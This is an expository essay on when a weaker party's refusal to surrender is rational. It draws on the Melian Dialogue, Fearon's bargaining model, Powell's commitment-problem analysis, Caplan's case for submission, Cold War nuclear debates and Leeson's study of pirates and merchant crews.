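# Surrender or Resistance: When a Weaker Party's Refusal Is Rational

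## The question and the game behind it

When one party can beat another in a fight, it can demand terms. The weaker party can then surrender, by accepting the terms without fighting or by stopping a fight already begun, or resist, by refusing the terms and bearing the fight that follows. Two bodies of theory bear on this choice. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and decision theory is the study of what it is rational for a single agent to do. On the simplest account, the weaker party compares what it would get by surrendering with what it would get by resisting, finds surrender better, and surrenders. Yet some weaker parties resist, including some that have almost no chance of winning. They may be making a mistake, or the comparison of payoffs may leave something out. This dispute is much older than game theory, and its most famous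 statement comes from Thucydides, a Greek historian of the fifth century BC.

### Melos, 416 BC

In the summer of 416 BC, during the war between Athens and Sparta, an Athenian fleet landed an army on Melos, a small Aegean island that Spartan colonists had settled. The Melians had refused to join the Athenian empire. They had stayed neutral at first and became openly hostile only after Athenian troops plundered their land. Bosworth (2009), in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, puts the invading force at 38 warships and 3,000 fighting men, against an island population of perhaps 3,000. Before doing any damage, the generals sent envoys to negotiate, and Thucydides presented the talks as a dialogue in *The Peloponnesian War* (book 5, chapters 84 to 116). It is uncertain how closely the dialogue follows the real exchange. The Victorian historian George Grote thought Thucydides invented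 it, while Bosworth thinks that something like it took place and that Thucydides learned the gist through the Athenian side.

Athens offered to let the Melians keep their land and, on Bosworth's reading, their institutions if Melos became a tribute-paying ally. If they refused, Athens would attack. The Athenian envoys would not discuss justice, which they thought counted only between sides of about equal strength. Otherwise, they said in Richard Crawley's translation, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". "Suffer" is a little misleading, because the Greek verb means to concede. Sententiae Antiquae's *The Strong and the Weak* (2025), a post on a classics blog, compares other English versions, in which the weak "accept", "grant" or "yield". The line is therefore a claim about how weaker parties choose, and the Melians chose differently.

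The envoys also argued that surrender would serve both sides. When the Melians asked how serving could be as good for them as ruling would be for Athens, the envoys answered that Melos would escape the worst and Athens would gain by not destroying it. Apart from the threat, this is a respectable economic argument, because a siege also burdens the winner and a ruined city pays no tribute.

The Melians proposed neutrality instead. The envoys said Athens could not accept this because its subjects believed it left islands free only out of fear of attacking them. The Melians then argued that they had a chance if they fought. They said that fortune in war is sometimes more even than the sides' numbers, that the gods might favour a just cause, and that Sparta would surely help its own colonists, if only out of shame. Submitting, they said, would mean giving up hope at once. The envoys replied that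 hope is for people with resources to spare, and withdrew to let the Melians think. The Melians again refused to give up in a moment the freedom of a city seven hundred years old.

The Athenians built a wall around the town and left part of their force to blockade it. The Melians twice captured a section of the siege lines, and the first time they carried off grain. Thucydides records no help from Sparta. In the winter Athens sent reinforcements, some people inside the town betrayed it, and Melos surrendered after all, now without terms. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery and later settled five hundred colonists on the island.

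Bosworth calls the resistance suicidal, and a precedent supports him. A few years earlier the town of Scione had revolted from Athens with Spartan encouragement, waited for help that never came, and met the same end. He also points out that the Melian magistrates kept the envoys away from the popular assembly, where some members would probably have favoured surrender. The ruling few were the ones who stood to lose their independence under Athens, but the whole city suffered the consequences of their choice. Game theory's standard models of war treat each side as a single agent with one set of preferences, which is a significant simplification when that side is a city.

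### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a prize. The other either accepts the division or rejects it, in which case both get their fallback payoffs. A payoff, or utility, is a number that represents how much a party values an outcome. In the simplest version, both fallback payoffs are zero. In a conflict, the fallback is a fight, and each side's fallback payoff is its *fighting payoff*, which is what it expects to gain from the fight minus what it expects to lose.

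Dal Borgo (2019), in *The Melian Dilemma*, reads the Melian talks as a game of this kind. Athens makes a single offer, its generals have no authority to improve it, and Melos answers once. She sets the value of independence to Melos at 1, destruction at −1, and surrender at some fraction x. Athens gets 1 − x if Melos submits and 0 if it has to destroy Melos. She leaves out the cost of the siege because neither side mentions it. Any positive x is better than −1, so on these payoffs Melos should accept. Dal Borgo explains the refusal as a misjudgement of odds in which the Melians gave too much weight to a small hope of avoiding a large loss. She thinks the Athenians were overconfident too, given how difficult the siege proved.

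Her numbers can also be used to calculate how good a chance the Melians needed. Let q be the chance that Melos holds out and keeps its independence. Resistance is worth q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so it beats surrender, which is worth x, only if q is greater than (1 + x)/2. If life under Athens kept a fifth of the value of independence, the Melians needed better than a 60 percent chance. For a one-in-ten chance to be worth taking, subjection would have to be worth less than −0.8, which is nearly as bad as annihilation. The Melians did call subjection slavery, but Bosworth replies that this was only a metaphor, whereas resistance led to actual enslavement. Much of the disagreement about whether they were rational is about the value of x, which depends on what the Melians valued and which an outsider can't simply infer from the terms of surrender.

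Game theorists solve an ultimatum game by *backward induction*: they begin with the last move, work out what the player making it would do, and then ask what the earlier player should do in the light of that. Suppose the prize is 100 coins and a refusal leaves both players with nothing. A responder who cares only about coins will accept even one, since one is more than none. The proposer can foresee this, so he offers one coin, or none at all if he expects the responder to say yes when it makes no difference to her. (Real players in laboratories often turn such offers down.)

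This solution is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which every player's choice is best at each point the game could reach, including the points it never does reach. The last condition excludes empty threats. Suppose a responder announces that she will refuse anything under 40 coins. If the proposer believes her, his best reply is to offer 40, and neither can then gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form an ordinary (Nash) equilibrium. But if he did offer one coin, refusing it would leave her one coin worse off. Subgame perfection excludes her strategy because she would not want to carry out the threat when the time came.

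Her strategy is also *dominated*, meaning that some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. "Accept everything" does as well as "refuse anything under 40" against an offer of 40 or more, and better against an offer of 1 to 39. But this comparison takes each possible offer as given, so it leaves out any effect her strategy might have on which offer she gets. Much of the debate about rational resistance is about whether that effect should count.

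### Why fighting is a puzzle

The room for a settlement depends on how much fighting would harm the two parties. Fearon (1995) showed this with a small model in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two parties divide a prize of size 1, and x is the share that goes to the stronger party. If they fight, the stronger party wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole prize. Whoever wins, fighting reduces the stronger party's payoff by a and the weaker party's by b. The stronger party's expected payoff from fighting is therefore p − a, and the weaker party's is 1 − p − b.

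The stronger party prefers a settlement to a fight if its share x is more than p − a. The weaker party gets 1 − x from a settlement, so it prefers one if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, or x is less than p + b. Both parties therefore prefer any division that gives the stronger party between p − a and p + b of the prize to war. These divisions form the *bargaining range*. Its width is a + b, the combined cost of the fight, so it exists whenever fighting has any cost, however uneven the odds.

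In Fearon's illustration, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each person $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each (half of 100, less 20), so any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

The result needs three assumptions. There is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side likes gambling for its own sake. And the prize is divisible, or the parties can make up the difference with money or concessions on other matters. Fearon thinks these are weak assumptions, and that seems right for most disputes between states, though a people's independence is harder to divide than territory. The costs a and b measure the burden of fighting *relative to what is at stake*. This matters especially for the weaker party, because a low b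 may mean either that it would lose little in a fight or that it cares so much about the prize that heavy losses seem small by comparison.

The bargaining range makes war hard to explain. An outcome is *Pareto-dominated* if some other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Every costly war is dominated, because some settlement in the range would have left both sides better off. Fearon argues that the usual explanations don't show why the two sides failed to reach one. Even if each side expects to gain more than it loses by fighting, that doesn't explain why they didn't find an agreement that would have given both of them more. The lack of a world government explains why a state is able to fight, but not why it would do better by fighting than by settling. Fearon's own explanations rest on information that each side has reason to hide or misstate, and on promises that one side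 would later have reason to break.

In the version of the model where one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand and both sides know all the payoffs, no war occurs. The first side demands p + b, the most the other will accept, and the other accepts. This is close to what the Athenian envoys expected on Melos.

### A weaker party that is certain to lose

In a numerical example, the prize is worth 100 and the stronger party is certain to win a fight. Fighting reduces the stronger party's payoff by 10 and the weaker party's by 20, so the stronger party ends up with 90 and the weaker party with −20.

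| Outcome | Stronger party | Weaker party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 90 | −20 | 70 |
| Settlement at the weaker party's best | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Settlement in the middle | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Settlement at the stronger party's best | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Fearon's formula gives a range of 90 to 120 for the stronger party's share, but the range stops at 100 because that is the whole prize. Any division that leaves the weaker party between 0 and 10 is better for both parties than fighting, except that at exactly 10 the stronger party is indifferent between the two.

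The stronger party makes a single demand, and we can solve the game by working backwards. If it demands all 100, the weaker party can accept and have 0 or resist and have −20, so it accepts. It would also accept any smaller demand, which would leave it with more than 0. The stronger party knows this, so it demands 100 and gets it. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Unlike in the game with coins, the result doesn't depend on how the weaker party breaks a tie, because surrendering everything still leaves it 20 better off than fighting. If the stronger party could also demand something else worth 19 to the weaker party, the weaker party would give that up too, since −19 is better than −20.

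Strength only partly explains why the stronger party gets everything. It fixes the bargaining range, which guarantees the stronger party about 90. The stronger party gets the last 10 because it alone makes the offer. If the weaker party made the only offer instead, backward induction would give it 10, or slightly less to ensure acceptance, since a stronger party offered 90 does no better by fighting. Waelchli and Shah (2017), in *Crisis Negotiations Between Unequals*, similarly conclude from Melos that a one-sided settlement does not follow from a disparity of power alone. The 10 is the most the weaker party could keep, so any case for resisting to get better terms concerns how much of that 10 it can get.

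The analysis also depends on the assumption that the stronger party is certain to win. If the weaker party instead believes that it has a chance q of winning, it expects 100q − 20 from a fight. When q is above 20 percent, it would rather fight than hand over everything. At 30 percent it expects 10, the most that a stronger party sure of victory would concede, and above that no agreement is possible. A fairly modest faith in Spartan rescue would therefore be enough to prevent agreement, and refusing would be rational given that belief, even if the belief were foolish. Setting the chance at zero excludes hope of winning as a reason to resist, so any remaining reasons would hold even against a party that cannot lose.

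### Prediction, advice and policy

A *utility-based argument* concludes that the weaker party will surrender, or that it should, because surrender gives it the higher payoff once the demand is made. "Will" and "should" are different conclusions, but the Athenians moved from the first to the second. The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* (2025), points out that they described what states supposedly always do and then used that description to tell Melos what to do. This is odd, as he says, because nobody would need to persuade the weak to yield if they always did.

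As a prediction, the argument failed, because the Melians refused. The envoys were wrong about the payoffs, wrong to assume that the Melians would act on them, or both. The refusal doesn't show which of these is true, and it doesn't show that refusing was wise.

As advice to a party already under threat, the argument is much harder to refute. Once the stronger party has demanded 100, the weaker party gets 0 by surrendering and −20 by resisting, however many weaker parties have refused in the past. Anyone who recommends resistance at this point has to argue that these payoffs are wrong, for instance because the stronger party won't keep to its terms, the weaker party values something the payoffs omit, or this fight will affect later ones.

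The remaining question is what **policy** the weaker party should have had before anyone threatened it. A policy is a rule for answering every possible demand, and it is judged as a whole. Suppose the stronger party had known beforehand that this weaker party would refuse any terms that left it with less than 5. The stronger party would have demanded 95 and got it, because demanding 100 would have led to a fight and a payoff of only 90. The weaker party would have kept 5 without fighting. If the stronger party doesn't know of the policy, or doesn't believe in it, it demands 100 and the weaker party loses 20 by following the policy. So it can be better to have been the sort of party that refuses, even though refusing is worse than giving in once the full demand has been made. Whether a rational agent can be that sort of party, and go through with the refusal if the policy fails, is one of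 the harder problems in the subject.

The Athenians judged their own conduct as a policy. They rejected Melos's offer to be a friendly neutral because of what their other subjects would conclude if they accepted, yet they told the Melians to consider only the facts in front of them. The Melians spoke of hope, honour, the gods and Sparta, but never quite made the corresponding argument for themselves, that a reputation for resisting might have kept the Athenian fleet at home. It was late to build that reputation with an army already camped on the island.

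## The case for surrender

Advocates of surrender argue that once the weaker party has to answer a demand, it can affect only what happens next. They can still agree that the demand is unjust, that the weaker party has every right to refuse it, and that deterring it would have been better.

### The argument from the moment of choice

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows. An asterisk marks the premises that its critics mainly dispute.

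1. The stronger party has made its demand, and nothing the weaker party does now can undo that.
2. The weaker party must either surrender or resist, and if it resists it will lose.
3. If it surrenders, the stronger party will keep to its terms.*
4. The payoffs count everything the weaker party cares about, and they are better for surrender than for fighting and losing.*
5. The choice affects nothing but this encounter.*
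6. A rational agent chooses the option with the best consequences from now on.
7. Therefore the weaker party should surrender.

In the numerical example above, surrender was worth 0 to the weaker party and fighting was worth −20, so surrender was better. The same reasoning applies after a fight has begun. Suppose the weaker party has already lost 12 and would lose another 8 by fighting to the end. It can't recover the 12, so it is choosing between −12 and −20, and it should surrender. Further losses don't recover earlier ones, though people often want to keep fighting so that the earlier losses will not have been for nothing.

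A defender of surrender can admit that any of the starred premises may fail, and reply that whether one does is a question of fact, to be checked case by case. (The sixth premise looks like common sense, but someone who judges policies as a whole may reject it too.)

### Caplan's argument from bias

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks people are bad at checking whether resistance can work, because they enjoy the idea of fighting back. In *Fight, Flight, Submission*, a post on his blog Bet On It, he recalls reading Art Spiegelman's *Maus* and other sad stories with his sons, who kept looking for the villain's weakness, as if there were always some way to beat an enemy by force. Caplan thinks most people do the same in what the economist Robin Hanson calls "far mode", the way people think about remote things. When they read a story or debate foreign policy, they want the threatened side to attack.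 In "near mode", the way people think about what is close and concrete, they almost always run or submit when faced with actual violence. Caplan also sees a "rhetorical asymmetry", a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Audiences usually welcome a speaker who urges a threatened group to fight, but they may call one who urges surrender a traitor even if he is right.

Caplan's fellow economist David Henderson wrote that he would defend himself against anyone who tried to kill him. In *What Will You Do If Someone Tries to Kill You?* (Bet On It), Caplan predicted that Henderson would run, as nearly everyone would, and that running would probably be wise even if he had every right to fight. Writing for Econlib in 2014, Caplan suspected that the ultimate objection to appeasement is that it seems unmanly. He finds this a poor objection because criminals and conquerors are the most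 macho men.

A 1958 episode in the US Senate fits his account. After a newspaper reported that the Defense Department was paying for studies of surrender, Senator Richard Russell proposed to ban federal spending on them and to withhold pay from officials who allowed them. The study behind the report was Paul Kecskemeti's *Strategic Surrender*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004) describes the study as a historical investigation and concludes that the amendment fixed a problem that hardly existed. Time magazine complained that the Senate had wasted a full day on the year's silliest issue.

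Caplan's evidence is mostly anecdotal, though the anecdotes are easy to recognise. If he is right, public enthusiasm for resistance is poor evidence that resistance is wise. That doesn't make surrender wise, because fear can distort judgement too. The comparison with individuals also has limits, because a person can usually run from an attacker but a city or a country can't. People's readiness to run is therefore weak evidence about whether a country should submit.

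Caplan made a separate argument about war on Econlib in 2011. He argues that even defensive wars do severe harm in the short run, above all to innocent bystanders, while their long-run benefits are highly uncertain. The defenders often lose, they could often have won by waiting or by non-violent resistance, fighting usually makes the invader more brutal, and the new rulers' policies often differ little from the old ones'. Since he thinks it wrong to harm innocents unless the benefits heavily outweigh the harm, he concludes that defensive war is rarely justified. For example, Stalinist occupation was terrible for Eastern Europe after 1945, but he doubts that anyone can say with confidence that an all-out guerrilla war against the Red Army would have turned out better.

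Several readers answered him with the example of Finland, which fought the Soviet Union in the winter of 1939–40. One, CBrinton, pointed out that Caplan's examples rely on guerrilla war, which blurs the line between soldiers and civilians. The Finns fought a conventional war against soldiers who had crossed their border, so they put far fewer bystanders at risk. They also knew Stalin's record, which gave them good reason beforehand to expect his rule to be much worse than their own. This last point is the best part of the reply, because Caplan warns that wars look easy to judge in hindsight.

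Another reader, Ari T, compared Finland with Estonia, which let Soviet forces in without a war. He put Finnish casualties at about 345,000, almost all soldiers, and Estonian casualties at more than 100,000, mostly civilians. He gave no source and said that a hand-picked pair proves little. Finland had roughly three times Estonia's population, so on his figures the two countries had similar casualties per head, and Finland stayed independent.

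CBrinton thinks South Korea was right to fight the North for the same reasons Finland was right to fight. A reader called darjen disagreed, citing Vietnam. Darjen argued that although the South lost there, the country is now much freer than North Korea and doesn't live under permanent threat of war, so both wars were useless. Tim Starr answered that the victorious Communists in Indochina went on to kill millions, and that people in Seoul live far better than people in Ho Chi Minh City. These comparisons depend heavily on which country and decade one picks.

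The other form is more damaging to Caplan. A reader called Tahtweasel argued that South Korea's readiness to resist has kept the peace for decades. (He also wrote that the North had never invaded. It did in 1950, but his point holds for the period since the armistice.) Wars prevented in this way can't appear in a list of wars that went badly, so Caplan's examples are a biased sample. Lars P called this the gaping hole in the argument: if a country announces that it won't fight, attacking it becomes more profitable. Anotherpanacea's *Caplan’s Pacifism* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who similarly thinks Switzerland did better by being ready to fight. These arguments don't show what a country should do once deterrence has failed and the invasion has begun.

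### The nuclear version

The argument from the moment of choice is strongest when resistance would mean nuclear war. Retaliation after a nuclear attack can't bring back the dead, and fighting over an ultimatum could destroy whatever the weaker party hoped to protect. The philosopher James Child therefore asks "Why not surrender?" in his 1986 book *Nuclear War*. By surrender he means giving up violent resistance, or at least nuclear resistance, and leaving the country's fate to an armed adversary. He rejects the idea and defends deterrence as both rational and moral. Surrender, he writes in a passage quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, would be "something very like selling ourselves into slavery". He thinks a people certainly has a right to resist that, and may have a duty to. But having a right to resist doesn't make resisting wise, so Caplan could accept the right without changing his advice.

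By then the dispute was almost thirty years old, and its slogan was "better red than dead", meaning that Communist rule was preferable to nuclear war. Christianity Today cited a 1958 report that the philosopher Bertrand Russell held this view, and *Civil Defense* says the American diplomat George Kennan later endorsed it too. Russell's position was more careful than the slogan. The Harvard Crimson found no call for surrender in his 1959 book, *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, which argues that people who would rather have no world than a Communist one should question their right to impose the death penalty on everyone who disagrees. In a passage of his autobiography reproduced in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, he recalled his horror at hearing Eleanor Roosevelt say that she would rather the human race were destroyed than see it succumb to Communism.

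The philosopher Jeff McMahan made the most careful argument for surrender. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), he argues that the slogan is too narrow because it leaves out people in other countries and everyone who might be born later. Once they are counted, he thinks, nuclear war is much worse than Soviet domination. He also takes up Russell's point that someone who would rather die than live under Soviet rule could still choose death if the Soviets won, but someone who would rather live could not choose life after a nuclear war.

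McMahan then compares policies by how likely each is to lead to nuclear war or to Soviet domination. Suppose, hypothetically, that nuclear war is five times as bad as Soviet domination, and that giving up nuclear weapons would lower the chance of war by 4 percentage points. On expected value alone, giving them up is worthwhile if it raises the chance of domination by less than 20 points. McMahan sets a stricter condition, that the chance of domination not rise by significantly more than the chance of war falls. He also concedes that the argument would be less likely to succeed if deterrence carried only a very small risk of war.

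His conclusion is more modest than the slogan. He argues that unilateral nuclear disarmament, combined with non-nuclear defence, would be better than the deterrence policy of the time, and that some third policy, such as keeping a minimal arsenal, might be better than either. He is recommending a different way of resisting, which makes defeat somewhat more likely.

Sidney Hook, an American philosopher who had debated Russell, gave the best reply to the case for surrender. He argued in *The Cold War and the West* (1962) that if the West says it would accept Communist rule rather than fight, it gives the Soviet government a reason to concede nothing. Surrender wouldn't guarantee survival either, because the Communist powers might later fight each other with nuclear weapons and leave the West, as Hook put it, "both Red and Dead". He also denied that war and surrender were the only alternatives,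 since the balance of terror had so far prevented both.

Hook's most interesting objection is that the argument for surrender would apply again after the first surrender. Some people hoped to surrender first and resist the occupation afterwards. Hook replied that a government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered resistance fighters unless the country handed them over. Everyone who had accepted the first ultimatum would have the same reason to accept this one. The writer for Foreign Policy In Focus later proposed surrendering and then resisting with hidden weapons and trained militias, and expected that a conqueror would not use nuclear weapons on a rich country it now owned. That seems plausible for a whole country but less so for a single town.

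Hook also imagined those who died fighting Hitler asking why they had to die resisting evils their survivors were willing to live under. This is moving but weaker as an argument, since a later surrender would not make those past deaths any worse. Someone can also consistently support a war that kills millions and oppose one that might kill everyone.

The Cold War ended without a nuclear war and without Soviet rule over the West, as Hook had expected. This is limited evidence for his side, because even if the chance of nuclear war had been one in five, the chance of a peaceful ending would still have been four in five. Hook's advice was also about how to avoid having to choose between war and surrender, so it gives little help to a government that has already received an ultimatum it believes.

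### Pirates and merchant crews

Merchant crews of the early eighteenth century faced the choice regularly, and they usually surrendered. Leeson (2010), in *Pirational choice*, explains why with a simple game. Pirates often had at least three times as many men and guns as their victims, so a merchant crew was unlikely to win. It could still kill or injure some of the pirates, damage their ship, or sink the cargo they wanted. The pirates therefore announced a policy of slaughter for crews that resisted and mercy for crews that gave in. The crew moves first in Leeson's game and the pirates respond. He ranks the outcomes like this, with 1 as the best:

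| Crew's choice | Pirates' response | Rank for the crew | Rank for the pirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Spare | 1 | 4 |
| Surrender | Spare | 2 | 1 |
| Resist | Slaughter | 3 | 3 |
| Surrender | Slaughter | 4 | 2 |

Working backwards from the pirates' choice, the crew can expect to be slaughtered if it resists, because the pirates prefer their third-best outcome to their worst. It can expect to be spared if it surrenders. The crew therefore surrenders, because it prefers its second-best outcome, surrendering and being spared, to its third-best, resisting and being slaughtered.

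The result depends on the pirates preferring to slaughter resisters rather than spare them. In a single encounter they would do better to spare them, since killing a captured crew brought no immediate gain and men who expected execution might make a last desperate attack. A crew that knew this would resist. The threat was believable because the pirates would meet other ships, and a reputation for sparing resisters would encourage later crews to fight. Edward Low's men cut off one victim's ears merely for proposing to resist. Bartholomew Roberts's crew killed everyone they found alive on a Dutch ship that had held out for four hours. Survivors and newspapers spread the news, and in 1718 the *Boston News-Letter* reported that such butchery had made sailors refuse to fight pirates.

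The pirates' promise to spare crews that surrendered was easier to believe, because killing them took effort, did nothing to discourage resistance, and would have taught later crews that they had nothing to lose by fighting. In an interview in Scientific American's *What Would Blackbeard Do?*, Leeson says cruelty worked only because the pirates kept it for behaviour they wanted to deter. The *Boston News-Letter* printed the articles of Low's company, which promised good quarter to those who asked for it.

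Victims also had to know that they were dealing with pirates. Spanish coast guard ships seized merchant vessels too, but the law limited what they could do to prisoners, so crews were more willing to fight them. When an unknown ship approached Captain William Wyer's vessel in 1718, his men said they would fight Spaniards but not pirates. When they learned that it was Blackbeard's crew, they abandoned ship. Pirates could identify themselves from a distance by flying the black flag. This added little to their risk, since they would hang anyway if caught, while a coast guard that flew it risked being hunted as a pirate. Some coast guards flew the flag anyway, so the signal wasn't perfect.

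Leeson admits that his history is partly conjecture, since pirates left few explanations of what they did. But the pattern of surrender is well supported. He quotes the historian David Cordingly, who judged that merchant ships surrendered without a fight in the great majority of cases. The British government passed a law in 1721 to make armed merchant ships resist, but the law failed.

The law also suggests how surrender can be sensible for each crew and still harm others. The sailors saved their lives by giving up a cargo that mostly belonged to someone else, and each easy capture made piracy more profitable. Surrender didn't always end the danger for the crew. Pirates tortured captives who hid valuables, so sailors had to keep complying to stay safe.

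### Often, but not always

Careful defenders of surrender claim only that it is often best, not that it always is. Caplan says that defensive war is *rarely* justified, and he honours Claus von Stauffenberg, the German officer who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. The claim that surrender is often best requires only that the disputed premises hold in many encounters, as they roughly did for a crew facing well-known pirates. The weaker party still has to work out whether they hold in its own case, which could be difficult even at sea. Leeson notes that a coast guard flying a false pirate flag may have had a motive to kill crews that surrendered, because survivors could have exposed it.

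## Why a promise of mercy may not be believed

The argument for surrender assumes that the stronger party will keep to its terms. Pirates usually did, to protect their reputation. Other stronger parties may have less to lose by breaking their word, and a weaker party that has laid down its arms can do little about it. If the weaker party expects betrayal, it may do better to fight while it still can, even if it expects to lose. It is still comparing payoffs, but it is weighing a fight against the treatment it expects after surrender, which may be much worse than the terms on offer.

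### Three explanations of war

Fearon gives three answers to the puzzle of why rational parties fight when they could settle.

His first answer is private information. Each side knows more about its own strength and determination than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate them to get a better deal. Before war broke out in 1904, for example, Russian leaders underrated the Japanese forces. Japan couldn't correct them just by announcing how good its forces were, because the Russians had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

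The second answer is a *commitment problem*, in which a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because a man who is killed after trusting the other can't retaliate by withdrawing his trust.

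The third answer is that the stakes may be indivisible, so no possible division falls within the bargaining range. Fearon thinks this is rarely the real obstacle.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem too. A war over something indivisible is like a lottery in which each side has some chance of winning the whole prize, but the fighting destroys part of its value. Both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds and not fight. If the Melians had one chance in ten of holding out, for instance, they and the Athenians could have drawn lots that gave Melos the same chance of winning. But nothing would have made the Athenians sail home if they lost the draw. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, in which both parties may prefer arbitration to an expensive trial, but only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

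The two remaining explanations are private information and commitment problems. Private information explains some refusals, since a weaker party may have misjudged its opponent or may hope that its opponent has misjudged it. But it can't explain a refusal by a party that knows it will lose and knows that the stronger party knows this too. If such a party is rational and cares only about the payoffs in the model, a commitment problem must explain its refusal.

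### When power will shift too far

The standard case is a declining state that could still fight its rising rival on fair terms today. The rival would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but it will have every reason to exploit it when the time comes. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. He suggests that Russian leaders in 1914 might have wanted to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but that such a promise would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth making.

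Powell worked out how large the shift in power has to be. In his model, two sides divide a prize of size 1 in every period. A payoff in the next period is worth δ times the same payoff now, where δ is a little less than 1, so the whole stream of prizes is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Either side can fight, which wastes some of the prize but secures that side an expected payoff. For the side gaining power, this payoff is G if it fights now and G′ if it fights in the next period. For the side losing power, it is L if it fights now.

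To keep the peace, the gaining side has to offer the losing side at least L. The most it can hand over at once is the whole of the current prize, which is 1. It can also promise to share later prizes, but nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less than G′, because it could get G′ by fighting. Its best believable offer is therefore 1 + δ(B − G′). Since 1 + δB equals B, this comes to B − δG′. The losing side fights if L is larger than that, which rearranges into Powell's condition:

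δG′ − G > B − (G + L)

The left side is the size of the coming shift in power, and the right side is what fighting would waste, which is also what the two sides save by settling. Peace fails when the shift is larger than the saving, because the side gaining power can't concede enough now, or believably promise enough later, to make up for what its opponent is about to lose.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1 per period, the rising side's chance of winning a fight is about to go from 30 to 50 percent, and fighting destroys a tenth of the prize. If the declining side fights now, it has a 70 percent chance of winning the remaining nine tenths, which is worth 0.63 per period. After the shift, the rising side can expect 0.45 from fighting, so it will leave its opponent at most 0.55. If both sides are patient, one generous payment at the start adds little over a long future, so the declining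 side fights now. The shift would lower its expected payoff from fighting by 0.18 per period, which is more than the 0.10 that peace would save.

The condition fits a declining power that could still win, but it is much harder to satisfy for a party that is already very weak. If the weaker party is certain to lose, fighting secures it nothing, so L is zero, or negative if its losses in the fight are counted. The stronger party's best offer can't be worth less than 1, because G′ can't be more than the entire stream. Any small payment is therefore enough to make the weaker party surrender. In the numerical example, where fighting is worth −20 to it, it would surrender for no payment.

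Distrust of the stronger party's promises can justify hopeless resistance only if surrender exposes the weaker party to something worse than fighting and losing. In Powell's model, a side that gives in can at worst end up with nothing. A party facing certain defeat would still choose that over a ruinous fight, so the expectation of broken promises doesn't by itself explain why it would resist.

### What a disarmed party can lose

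In the running example, suppose the stronger party offers a settlement that leaves the weaker party 5. It makes this offer because a fight would reduce its own payoff by 10. But the terms require the weaker party to disarm. Once disarmed, the weaker party can no longer inflict that loss, so the stronger party no longer has the reason it had for making the offer.

If the stronger party only takes back the 5, the weaker party ends with 0, which is still 20 better than fighting. Suppose instead that, with probability q, the stronger party uses its new freedom to inflict a loss of 100, perhaps by enslaving the population or driving it out. Surrender is then worth 5 − 100q on average, and fighting is still worth −20, so the weaker party should resist if q is greater than 1/4.

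It doesn't have to think betrayal likely, then. It could believe that the stronger party will probably keep its word, with a 70 percent chance of mercy, and still be right to fight. The threshold depends heavily on how bad the betrayal would be:

| Loss if the stronger party betrays the weaker party | Resist if the chance of betrayal exceeds |
|---|---|
| 25 or less | Never |
| 50 | 50 percent |
| 100 | 25 percent |
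| 500 | 5 percent |

The calculation assumes that a party that fights and loses suffers a loss of only 20. But a defeated party is usually disarmed, just like one that surrenders, and the winner can inflict the same harm on it. Let r be the chance that the stronger party inflicts the loss of 100 after winning a fight. Resistance is then worth −20 − 100r, and the weaker party should resist only if q, the chance of that loss after surrender, is more than 25 percentage points higher than r.

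A stronger party's cruelty toward those who resist often makes surrender more sensible, even when its promises of mercy are doubtful. Pirates slaughtered crews that resisted, and the Athenians killed the men of Melos after a siege. Betrayal after an early surrender could hardly have been worse for the Melians than what followed their resistance, so distrust of Athens gave them little reason to fight unless they thought they might win.

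The argument works better when a losing fight would leave the weaker party with some of its strength. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, calculate that 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory for one side. They object that the usual commitment-problem account doesn't explain how fighting makes a settlement possible between two sides that couldn't trust one before and still have armies in the field. In their own model, a large shift of power is necessary for war but not sufficient. Peace fails at first because both sides are so eager to settle that neither can convincingly threaten a long war against an opponent who launches a surprise attack. The destruction eventually makes that threat believable by reducing what both sides stand to gain from continuing.

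Their count covers all kinds of wars, including many between fairly equal states, so it doesn't show how often a much weaker party escapes total defeat. But a state that is "certain to lose" may be certain to lose only the disputed prize and still keep its army, as Finland did in 1940. In autumn 1939 the Soviet Union had demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns refused largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press them for more, as he was already doing in the Baltic states. He thinks Stalin's inability to credibly promise not to may have contributed to a war that neither side wanted, though private information also caused trouble in those talks. The Finns lost the war and had to give up territory, but kept their army and government.

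### Threats need assurances

A stronger party that wants surrender has to make the weaker party believe both its threat to attack if refused and its *assurance*, the promise that whoever complies will be spared and not asked for more. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, points out that a threat is meant to give its target a choice. "One more step and I shoot" gives someone a reason to stop only if he believes that stopping will keep him alive. In another chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling makes the same point about certain death, which may stun a victim but leaves him nothing to decide.

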